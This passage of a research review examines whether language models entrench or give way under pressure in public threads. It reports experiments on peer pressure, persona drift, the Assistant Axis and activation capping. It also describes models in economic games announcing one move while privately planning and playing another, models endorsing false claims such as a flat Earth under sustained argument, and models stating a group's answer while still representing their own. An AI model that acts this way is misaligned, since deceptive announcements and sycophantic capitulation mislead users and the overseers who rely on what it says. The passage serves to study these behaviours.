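The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, became less confident with each additional opponent. The five stronger models kept their initial answers even when two of the three peers opposed them, and GPT-4o, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini were most confident in that situation. When all three peers were opponents, the probability of the initial answer fell below one half in 41.5 per cent of the stronger models' trials and 91.5 per cent of the weaker models'. The comparison includes only two weaker models, and Wang and Koch acknowledge that the stronger ones are also mostly newer.

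Wang and Koch compare this to people facing a unanimous majority, who also resist much better once a single ally joins them. An ally could help a model simply by supplying an argument, but that doesn't explain the most interesting part of the result, which is that one ally helps more than three.

Wang and Koch's measure of confidence may explain this result. They tracked the probability of the exact number the model first gave, and the allies did not always argue for that number. If a model answers 5 and three allies argue for 7, it may move to 6 or 7. It would then be more extreme in its original direction, but the measure would record a loss of confidence in 5. Additional supporters also helped less when the peers' positions were further from the model's own, which is consistent with this explanation. The average position on the scale would show whether full support weakened the stance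 or made it more extreme.

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more confident, by 0.25 and 0.22 respectively, even when all three peers argued against them. This looks like the clearest case of digging in among these experiments, but there was no control in which the model answered a second time without hearing from peers. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing Gemma its own first answer raised its confidence by 0.21 with no opposition, so a model could show a similar gain here even if it ignored its peers.

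The gains are also larger than the paper's other figures seem to allow. Elsewhere in the paper, the least confident model gives its preferred answer an average probability of about 0.69. A model starting there can gain at most 0.31, yet GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.39 with one ally. The third study may have measured the starting point differently. Comparisons between the columns are safer than the absolute values, because each model's starting point should be the same in every column.

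If the pattern holds in public threads, a model would be most likely to yield when everyone opposes it, and a single defender could be enough to make it hold its position. But the peers in this study reasoned politely about moral dilemmas, and a defender in a real thread may offer only encouragement.

### Breaking public promises

If publicity binds a model to its words, a model that has announced what it will do should do it even when it would gain by doing something else. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games from economics. In one of them, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. If four players all contribute everything, each gets 7.5 tokens. If one player promises five tokens but keeps them while the others contribute everything, that player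 gets 5 + (15 × 1.5) / 4 = 10.625 and each of the others gets 5.625.

The prompt gave the model its own public announcement and the others' announcements, and requested its actual move. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Departures that increased the model's own payoff without hurting the group were more common than those at the group's expense. Most models seldom acknowledged in their explanations that they were breaking a promise, though the prompt had requested only brief reasoning.

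These figures make the announcements seem less influential than they were. Shi and colleagues assigned the models every possible announcement in turn, including many that no sensible player would make. A model that ignored its announcement would still sometimes match it by chance. It would break its word half the time in the three games with two possible moves and five times out of six in the three games with six, an average of about 67 per cent if the games count equally. GPT-5-mini, at 66.7 per cent, broke its word as often as such a model would, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to that rate. Most of the others were below it, and Qwen3-30B was far below, which suggests that their announcements influenced them somewhat even though the prompt told them to maximise their payout.

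Models also break announcements they write themselves. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Llama-4-Maverick went against its announcement in 98.6 per cent of its decisions in a game about whether to go to a crowded bar. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent, depending on the game.

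These agents had made a private statement as well as a public one, and they often followed the private one. In the bar game, Llama-4-Maverick had already planned to break more than 96 per cent of the promises it broke. In roughly 95 per cent of all its decisions, then, it planned one move, announced another and did what it had planned. A public statement can therefore have almost no influence on what a model does next, even when the model wrote it moments earlier. Private statements don't necessarily constrain a model more, since the same incentives may have shaped both the plan and the move.

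Some agents kept their word more often in later rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the opening round but only 6 per cent in the next, after it had seen the results and rated how far it trusted the other players. It then broke between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90 per cent of its announcements in that game, and it became less reliable over time in another game, where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost. Shi and colleagues note that the improvements could reflect learning or just sensitivity to the prompt. Either way, the agents that improved had announced their moves publicly from the start, so publicity alone was not enough to make them reliable.

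In the games, a model had a clear payoff for breaking its promise about the next move, whereas a bot defending an opinion in a thread often has nothing to gain by dropping it. Neither study compared a public announcement with an otherwise identical private one, so neither measures the effect of publicity directly. They are still evidence against the idea that a model will stand by a statement simply because others have seen it. When a bot stands by its posts, an operator should look first for another reason, such as an instruction to be consistent, a reward for standing firm or the influence of the earlier posts' content on the next reply.

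## What happens inside a model when it has already answered

An earlier post can affect a model's next reply only through the calculations the model makes as it reads the post. Researchers can record and change those calculations to test how an earlier answer affects later ones and to look for disagreement that the model does not express.

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer reads from and adds to this shared memory. At the first layer, the list records little more than which token it belongs to. By the last layer, it contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

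Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Researchers often find a direction by subtracting the activations for one text from those for another that differs in one respect. They can then remove the direction by setting every activation to the same value along it, such as the average. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the direction is the first number, and the average value along it is 1. Removing the direction gives (1, 4). Some directions track broad properties. The Assistant Axis, for example, tracks how far a model has moved from its usual persona.

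### Planting a Yes or a No

Armstrong's experiment tested 22 open models by planting a Yes or No before a different question about the same subject. The largest model was about 150 times the size of the smallest. Three of the models were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 19 were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to answer as assistants.

Each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups had six yes-or-no questions. Asking every pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. The system prompt was an instruction to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey. The coupling, κ, is the log-odds of a Yes to the second question after a planted Yes to the first, minus the log-odds after a planted No.

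Suppose the first question is "Is chess a sport?" and the second is "Is chess physically demanding?". In this invented example, the model says Yes to the second question with probability 0.20 after a planted Yes and 0.35 after a planted No:

κ = log(0.20 / 0.80) − log(0.35 / 0.65) = −1.39 − (−0.62) = −0.77

The coupling is negative, and the odds of a Yes after a previous Yes are a little under half the odds after a No. If the two probabilities were swapped, the coupling would be +0.77.

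In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, changing the first answer moved the probability of answering Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, it moved by 71 points. For about two thirds of the question pairs, the model assigned at least 99 per cent probability to its answer when asked the second question alone, so even a large shift in log-odds could leave the answer unchanged. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that the order of survey questions can also change people's answers dramatically.

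### A single shared direction

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activations at a planted No from those at a planted Yes:

d = h(Yes) − h(No)

Here h is the activation at the answer token in a given layer, and d is the question's commitment direction. d depends only on that question, because the second question has not yet appeared. Even so, pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. On subjects held back for testing, the rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

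Averaging these directions gives one shared direction for each model. When Armstrong removed it across a band of layers, at most 15 per cent of the coupling remained in any model, or at most 17 per cent when the pairs were sorted by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75 per cent in the instruction-tuned models. An answer about whether politicians are honest therefore affects later answers through much the same mechanism as an answer about whether penguins are cute.

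This information reaches later tokens through attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The ten most important heads carried the whole effect in the smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28 and 40 per cent of it in the two largest. Persuasion by other people may depend on fewer parts. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces it mainly to a few heads that copy whichever answer option they attend to, and persuasive text works by changing which option they attend to. A method that blocks persuasion by users might therefore leave the effect of the model's own answers in place.

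### When an earlier Yes makes the next one less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive, so an earlier Yes more often made the next Yes less likely. The positive share was close to half in seven of these models (41 to 48 per cent) and about 20 per cent or lower in five. In all three base models, most couplings were positive.

The next table compares those base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The last two columns show the share of questions for which a push along the shared direction toward Yes moved the answer toward No.

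| Model | Positive couplings, base | Positive couplings, tuned | Reversed questions, base | Reversed questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same Qwen3-4B base, had only 12 per cent positive couplings and 96 per cent reversed questions. Instruction tuning seems to change how a model uses the direction on the second question, although this is based on only three pairs of models.

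A negative coupling can be consistent. For example, a model that has called a tomato a fruit should be less likely to call it a vegetable. But such opposites can't explain the lowest figures. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about good qualities, such as whether most nurses are honest or competent, and pairs of those five make up about a sixth of the whole set. Only 12 per cent of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's couplings were positive, so it must sometimes have become less likely to credit a group with one good quality after crediting it with another.

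Changing the system prompt can reverse the pattern. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12 to 81 per cent. The share changed much less in the other five models tested this way, ranging from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 17. So in some models, the persona an operator assigns could determine whether a bot's earlier posts push its later ones in the same or the opposite direction.

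These results are evidence against the idea that an early statement generally pushes a model further in the same direction. They don't test entrenchment directly, because the second question always differs from the first. A model could keep insisting that chess is a sport while becoming less willing to call it physically demanding.

### The cost of removal and the limits of planted answers

Removing the shared direction at every token badly damaged some models. Armstrong measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by at most 9 per cent in 14 of the instruction-tuned models, but it rose by 81 per cent in Qwen3-32B and to 15 times its original level in Gemma-2-27B. Most of the damage came from altering the first token of the text, where many models have unusually large activations. When Armstrong left that token unchanged,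 perplexity rose by 10 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3 per cent in the others, and the coupling still largely disappeared.

Even then, three small models switched between Yes and No on 22 to 40 per cent of questions asked on their own. Armstrong concludes that the direction partly reflects a general tendency to say yes or no. The experiment never put the same Yes in the user's turn, so it also can't show that the direction is specific to the model's own answers. If a user's Yes had the same effect, "commitment" would be a misleading name for it.

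Armstrong lists other limits. The answers are single words that the model did not write, and the questions come from a simulated survey, not a conversation. The tests of side effects leave out tasks in which a model needs to stay consistent, where removing the direction could do harm. A fuller reply might leave more in the activations than a Yes or No does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that information about Gemma 3 27B's confidence gathers at one point in the text and that the model seems to retrieve it later to state its confidence.

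A model's own choices can also strongly affect its later preferences. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, researchers let a model pick one of its options at random and kept the pick in the context. The model's later preference matched the pick in about 99 per cent of cases. The model also gave reasons for whichever option it had picked, which shows that the reasons a model gives after a choice need not be what caused it.

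Longer planted replies may be less realistic. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models a made-up earlier reply that contradicted a stable preference, such as one for indie games over blockbusters, and asked for a final answer. In 28 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, did not identify the planted reply as text it hadn't written. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how five instruction-tuned models processed their own text and one another's. Each predicted the next word with more certainty when the text was its own. Experiments with planted replies could therefore underestimate the effect of a model's own words. Models were most certain when they both wrote and read the text as their default assistant persona, so the effect may differ for a bot with an assigned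 persona.

### Giving in while keeping the premise

Nobody in these experiments disputed the model's answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the activations of models that had just abandoned a correct answer to join a unanimous group. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations into the words that those activations make the model more likely to write at some point. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the lens with a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8 without writing the word "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

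Ni and Zou used questions with the same kind of hidden step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Four models first answered alone, and Ni and Zou kept only the questions the models got right. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and each model answered again. Neither the question nor the agents mentioned Spain, so the lens could show whether the model was still using Spain as a premise when it began to answer "Rome".

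The researchers looked for the premise because an earlier search for the answer had failed. In that test, a coordinator told the model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The method did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew which letter it was.

The researchers scored the premise by how often it appeared among the lens's top 100 words in layers chosen in advance, minus the same rate for an unrelated place. Among agents that gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. So some agents stated the group's answer while still representing the premise of their own answer. The exact scores depend on the cut-off, and with only the top 10 words they fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others.

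This is firmer evidence of unexpressed disagreement than the off-the-record answers that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues collected, because no prompt invited the agents to be candid. But Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. In exploratory tests, they checked whether the model could still use the original premise. Strengthening the pattern for that premise brought back the original answer in 41 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened the pattern for an unrelated place. Strengthening the original premise did not have this effect in Gemma or Llama.

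A low score doesn't show that the group persuaded the agent either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong answer whatever they believed, nearly all complied. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models, even though nobody had argued against the agents' original answers.

### Hiding the earlier answer

Ni and Zou tested whether the agents were just reading the premise back from their earlier answers by repeating the second round with those answers replaced by "(answer submitted)". In another version, they left out the first round, so the agents answered for the first time after hearing the group.

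| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The premise was present in all four models when the earlier answer was hidden, so they could work it out again from the question. The premise scores cover only agents that gave in. Hiding the answer changed which agents gave in, so the last two columns cover different sets of agents.

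Qwen3.5-4B gave in 81 points less often when it could see its earlier answer than when a placeholder hid it, which is a large self-commitment effect. The difference was 34 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 11 in Gemma. Ni and Zou treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had not registered predictions about them. The placeholder may have had an effect of its own, since Qwen3.5-4B gave in less often with no earlier turn than with a hidden answer. It still gave in 54 points less often when it could see its answer than when there was no earlier turn.

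Llama did the opposite and gave in more often when it could see its earlier answer. Its rate was 30 points higher than with no earlier answer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which gave in 33 points more often when the objection came after its answer than when it came before. The format may explain part of the contrast with the other models. Llama worked in a chat, with the group's answers in the user's turn, while the others continued a plain transcript. Repeating the agent's earlier line is an easy way to continue a transcript, whereas a chat user who reports disagreement and asks again may seem to imply that the first answer was wrong.

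Ni and Zou hid only correct answers, so seeing the answer helped three of the models keep a correct one. The same resistance to change would also make a wrong answer harder to correct. In *The Cost of Conversation*, deleting six video models' earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

Whether a visible answer helps depends on how often the first answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, critics always argue for the one the bot didn't give, and right and wrong answers are equally easy to dislodge. If r is the share of first answers that are right and s is the share that the bot switches, then:

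final accuracy = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s

For Qwen3.5-4B, s is 8 per cent when the model sees its earlier answer and 89 per cent when it doesn't. At those rates, a bot that starts out right 90 per cent of the time would end up right 84 per cent of the time if it saw its answer and 19 per cent if it didn't. For a bot that starts out right only 40 per cent of the time, the figures would be 42 per cent if it saw its answer and 58 per cent if it didn't. Real models may do better, because wrong answers can be easier to change than right ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, Gemma changed its wrong answers far more often than its right ones.

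Wrong arguments can also be more persuasive when they appear in the model's own turns. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) took 400 questions that Llama-3.1-8B otherwise got right and gave it three other models' arguments for wrong answers. It changed its answer on 76 per cent of the questions when the arguments were in the user's turn and on 98 per cent when they were in its own turns. With deliberately weak arguments, the figures were 30 and 93 per cent.

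Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the same text was at least as effective when presented as a software tool's output. User messages may influence Llama less than text from other sources does. Either way, a bot's old posts could influence the model more when they appear as its own turns than when they appear in a transcript of the thread.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that pressure in the user's turn weakened patterns of the model's normal reasoning and did not activate a separate pattern for agreeing. Llama's low premise score with its answer visible is consistent with this. But its score of 0.25 with the answer hidden shows that a model can give in without erasing the premise. Training models to please users doesn't seem to be the main reason they give in, since base models gave in at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. A single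 peer who argued for the correct answer reduced switching by 54 to 73 points, whether the arguments were in the user's turn, the model's own turns or a tool's output.

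## Persona and stance over long conversations

Experiments with a planted "Yes" or one unanimous group test a single step of a conversation, but a hostile thread can run to dozens of replies. If expressing a persona or stance commits a model to it, the commitment should grow with each reply. Researchers who have followed models over many turns have mostly found instead that assigned personas fade and stances give way when a user keeps pressing. None of their experiments includes an audience, so they test the effects of a growing context, including the model's own replies, but not the effects of publicity or an audience.

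### Drift within eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French or to express lots of joy. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers went back to that round, replaced the other copy's message with a set question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely a text is to be French.

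In 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own prompts. Each also began to follow the other's prompt, which it could know only from the other's replies. A bot in an angry thread could likewise pick up the thread's manner and lose its own. Li and colleagues called the effect "persona drift" in an earlier version of the paper, although only one of their five prompt categories concerned the agent's character. The others covered matters such as language, answer format and facts to remember.

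Their proposed explanation is attention decay. When a model writes a token, each attention head spreads its attention over all the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of n tokens is:

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, n)

Here α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the context is t tokens long. If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be n/t, so a 100-token prompt would get 10 per cent of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent after 2,000. In Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share instead stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies.

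Li and colleagues account for this pattern with a simplified mathematical model. In it, the tokens a language model writes stay in a narrow region of its activation space, while another speaker's less predictable text widens that region. The account therefore implies that only other people's messages weaken the prompt's influence. Li and colleagues present attention decay as a hypothesis, and their measurements show only that attention to the prompt falls in conversations where drift also occurs. The measurements come from a smaller model than the main experiment used.

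### Fictional characters over 100 rounds

Newer models keep a persona for longer, but it still fades. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, at the smallest, 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each conversation lasted 102 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user asked for practical help that real people had sought from chatbots, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed the questions in advance, so the user never reacted to the model's replies.

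A second model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, for style and for staying in character. All three scores fell over time. In the practical conversations, they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. Even the longest conversations fit within the models' context windows, so a lack of space did not cause the drop.

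Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the same conversations without a persona to see what the characters were fading into. Over the rounds, the characters' scores on a personality test moved away from their assigned traits and toward those of the plain models. By the end, a text-mining program found 41 per cent fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from the plain models' replies. The characters at first answered dangerous questions more often than the plain models did, but they refused more of them as the conversations went on. Fading would therefore improve a bot whose operator had given it a vicious character, but it would make a bot meant to tutor by asking questions worse at its job.

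By the end of an interview, the context held about a hundred of the model's own replies, most of them in character. If each reply had increased the model's commitment to the persona, the persona should have grown stronger, but it weakened. It lasted longer in the interviews than in the practical conversations, either because the earlier replies helped sustain it or because the questions kept prompting it. Keeping the questions and replacing the replies with neutral ones would show which. All the models lost some of the persona, though larger models lost less.

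### Finding the Assistant Axis

Most chatbots have a default persona even when the operator assigns none, because developers train them to behave as a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far it has moved from this default. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction in four steps:

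1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A second model judged whether each answer fully took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one point for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.
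4. They subtracted the average of the role points from the point for the default persona. The result is the Assistant Axis.

Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end of the axis, while ghosts, hermits and bards lie near the other. The axis influences the persona as well as tracking it, because the models became more willing to take on other identities when the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end. For example, Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. The axis measures something different from Armstrong's commitment direction, which tracks whether the model has just answered Yes or No.

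Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind for up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the default persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI systems are aware of themselves. The pattern was the same for all three tested models, regardless of which of three models played the user.

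One message that caused drift was "You're still hedging, still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". People who attack a bot in public may well write similar messages, so a hostile thread could move a model away from its default persona without anyone assigning it a new one. But Lu and colleagues did not test insults, and each of their conversations had only one user.

### Whether each reply builds on the last

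Lu and colleagues also report a result that seems to count against a build-up of commitment. They converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

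This is weaker evidence than it first appears. Let y(t) be the position of reply t and m(t) the message before it, and consider two simple possibilities:

- No memory: y(t) = f(m(t)) + noise
- Build-up: y(t) = y(t − 1) + g(m(t)) + noise

If the build-up formula were right and the push g varied a lot between messages, the latest message should predict the change well, and it didn't. But the latest message would also predict the change poorly if the model moved by the same amount after every reply, whatever the user wrote. And the latest message could predict the model's position even if earlier turns had caused the drift, because a message about panic attacks, for example, probably comes from a therapy-like conversation.

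The regression did not include the previous position as a predictor, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation so far. A direct test would send the same late message in a new conversation, or keep all the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies.

One of their case studies is closer to such a test. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position moved away from the assistant end, and it gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, but ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Its unethical replies were still in the context but did not keep it in the role. This is only one conversation, but the result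 is what we would expect if the persona mostly follows the current request.

### Capping and its costs

Lu and colleagues use the axis to limit drift, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is an activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the activation's position along the axis. τ is the lowest position allowed, so the method sets a floor, despite its name. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

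The researchers set τ near the average position of the default persona and applied the formula to every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent according to the paper, or roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's summary of it. It did not reduce performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

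These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using the same tests. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API don't have. For a public bot, the more important unknown is how capping affects a character the operator wants. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker while refusing the harmful requests or suggesting ethical alternatives. But none of the four performance tests measures whether a capped model can sustain a trait such as sarcasm for a hundred replies.

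In another case study, capping changed how Qwen responded to a simulated user who insisted that it was conscious. Without capping, Qwen hedged at first but gave up its caution under repeated pushback, and when the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping and the same user messages, it kept hedging. The uncapped conversation escalated toward the user's view, so it is an example of capitulation and persona drift rather than entrenchment.

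### Stated preferences in coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short, but real ones can last for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns, in which people had worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

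Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3. It gave a 3 to answers in the usual assistant manner, such as those that disclaimed having preferences, and a 0 to answers that picked Python and praised it. The researchers subtracted the score after the real session from the score after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same turns. A positive gap therefore means that the session's content, not just its length, moved the model's answers away from the usual assistant manner.

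The study compared 23 models on one long Claude Code session. The table shows average scores for seven of them on five questions, asked at 12 points in the session.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
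| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Llama stayed reserved. Opus 4.1 also looks stable, but it scored below 1 even after the filler, so its reserve had little room to fall.

The drift did not build up. When the researchers repeated the test on all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already there at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. It hardly changed when the agent replaced its older context with a summary. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect as the real ones. The models were therefore not becoming committed to particular things they had said. Most of the 23 models had not written the replies in their context, which came from Claude.

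The size of the effect is uncertain. Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.165 when scored by the main judge. Five judge models gave conflicting results on whether the gap was positive, and their combined estimate was 0.037. The gap also varied widely among newer models tested in September 2026, from 1.20 in Claude Opus 5 to 0.01 in GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.16.

It is also debatable whether stating a preference departs from the persona. The scoring counts a disclaimer as correct, but a developer who had trained a model to discuss its preferences openly would consider a stated preference in character.

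Ding and colleagues reversed the change with a short reminder, an inserted exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a terse reply. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for around 100 further messages. Similarly structured exchanges on unrelated subjects raised the score to only about 2. The reminder roughly describes the replies the judge scores highly, so part of the gain comes from the model following instructions. Even so, the result shows that the thousands of earlier steps had not made the change permanent. In the four Claude models tested, the reminder worked better in a recent user message than in the system prompt.

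### A user who keeps arguing

The users in the coding sessions were not trying to change the model's mind. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models kept their stance under sustained pressure to accept five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

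Each model began by rejecting the claim. The user then tried up to 20 moves of four kinds:

- appeals to friendship and trust
- arguments that a model trained on text can't really know anything
- criticism of the way the model was arguing
- demands that the model apply its earlier concessions to the claim

None of the moves offered evidence for the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment about the true one, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

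All eight older models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough to persuade them. After one such appeal, DeepSeek Reasoner replied, "Just you and me. The Earth is flat." Some of the newer models rejected these appeals and named the contradiction the user was trying to create, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They were more vulnerable to arguments about knowledge and to criticism of how they argued, and all of them eventually gave way.

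The newer models tended to give way in stages. They first conceded a general point, such as that their confidence only reflects their training data, then accepted that it applied to the specific claim, and finally abandoned their position. Their own words may have helped move them away from that position rather than entrench them in it. The context contained both the original rejection and the later concession, and the user kept returning to the concession. Nikeghbal and colleagues saw something similar when they told models that an argument for the wrong answer was the model's own. Sokol and colleagues did not rerun their conversations with the concessions removed or credited to someone else, so it is unknown how much the models' own concessions influenced them.

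The results also don't show how often a model gives way. A model counted as having given way if it did so in any of five runs. Suppose it had a 2 per cent chance of giving way at each turn, independently of the other turns. Over five runs of 20 turns, or 100 turns in all, the probability that it gives way at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real turns aren't independent, but a model that almost always holds firm could get the same mark as one that always gives way.

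The paper is also inconsistent about whether a run ended when the model gave way. The methods section says it did, but the caption to the main results says every conversation continued for all 20 turns. Only full 20-turn runs could show whether a model returns to the truth after giving way.

### What to compare the pressure with

Models change some answers even when nobody objects, so a count of changed answers on harder questions needs Huang and Zhang's control, which is a replay without the user's objection. Random changes are a smaller concern with claims as absurd as Sokol and colleagues', because a model will almost never call the Earth flat unprompted. For these claims, a more useful control would be a long, friendly conversation about what models can know, with no demand that the model change its view. Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own workings moves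 it away from its default persona, and the arguments that worked on the newer models applied this kind of pressure. Those models may have changed their stance because their persona had already drifted. Researchers could test this in an open model by tracking its position on the Assistant Axis during the argument and checking whether capping prevents the reversal.

A model that resists pressure can still change its stance. In the 2025 study by Geng and colleagues on accumulating context, relevant facts often changed GPT-5's stated beliefs. Such changes can be reasonable and aren't necessarily capitulation. But an operator who expects a newer model to hold its position because it ignores insults and appeals to friendship could still see that position change as a thread fills with arguments.

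### Which outcome is commonest

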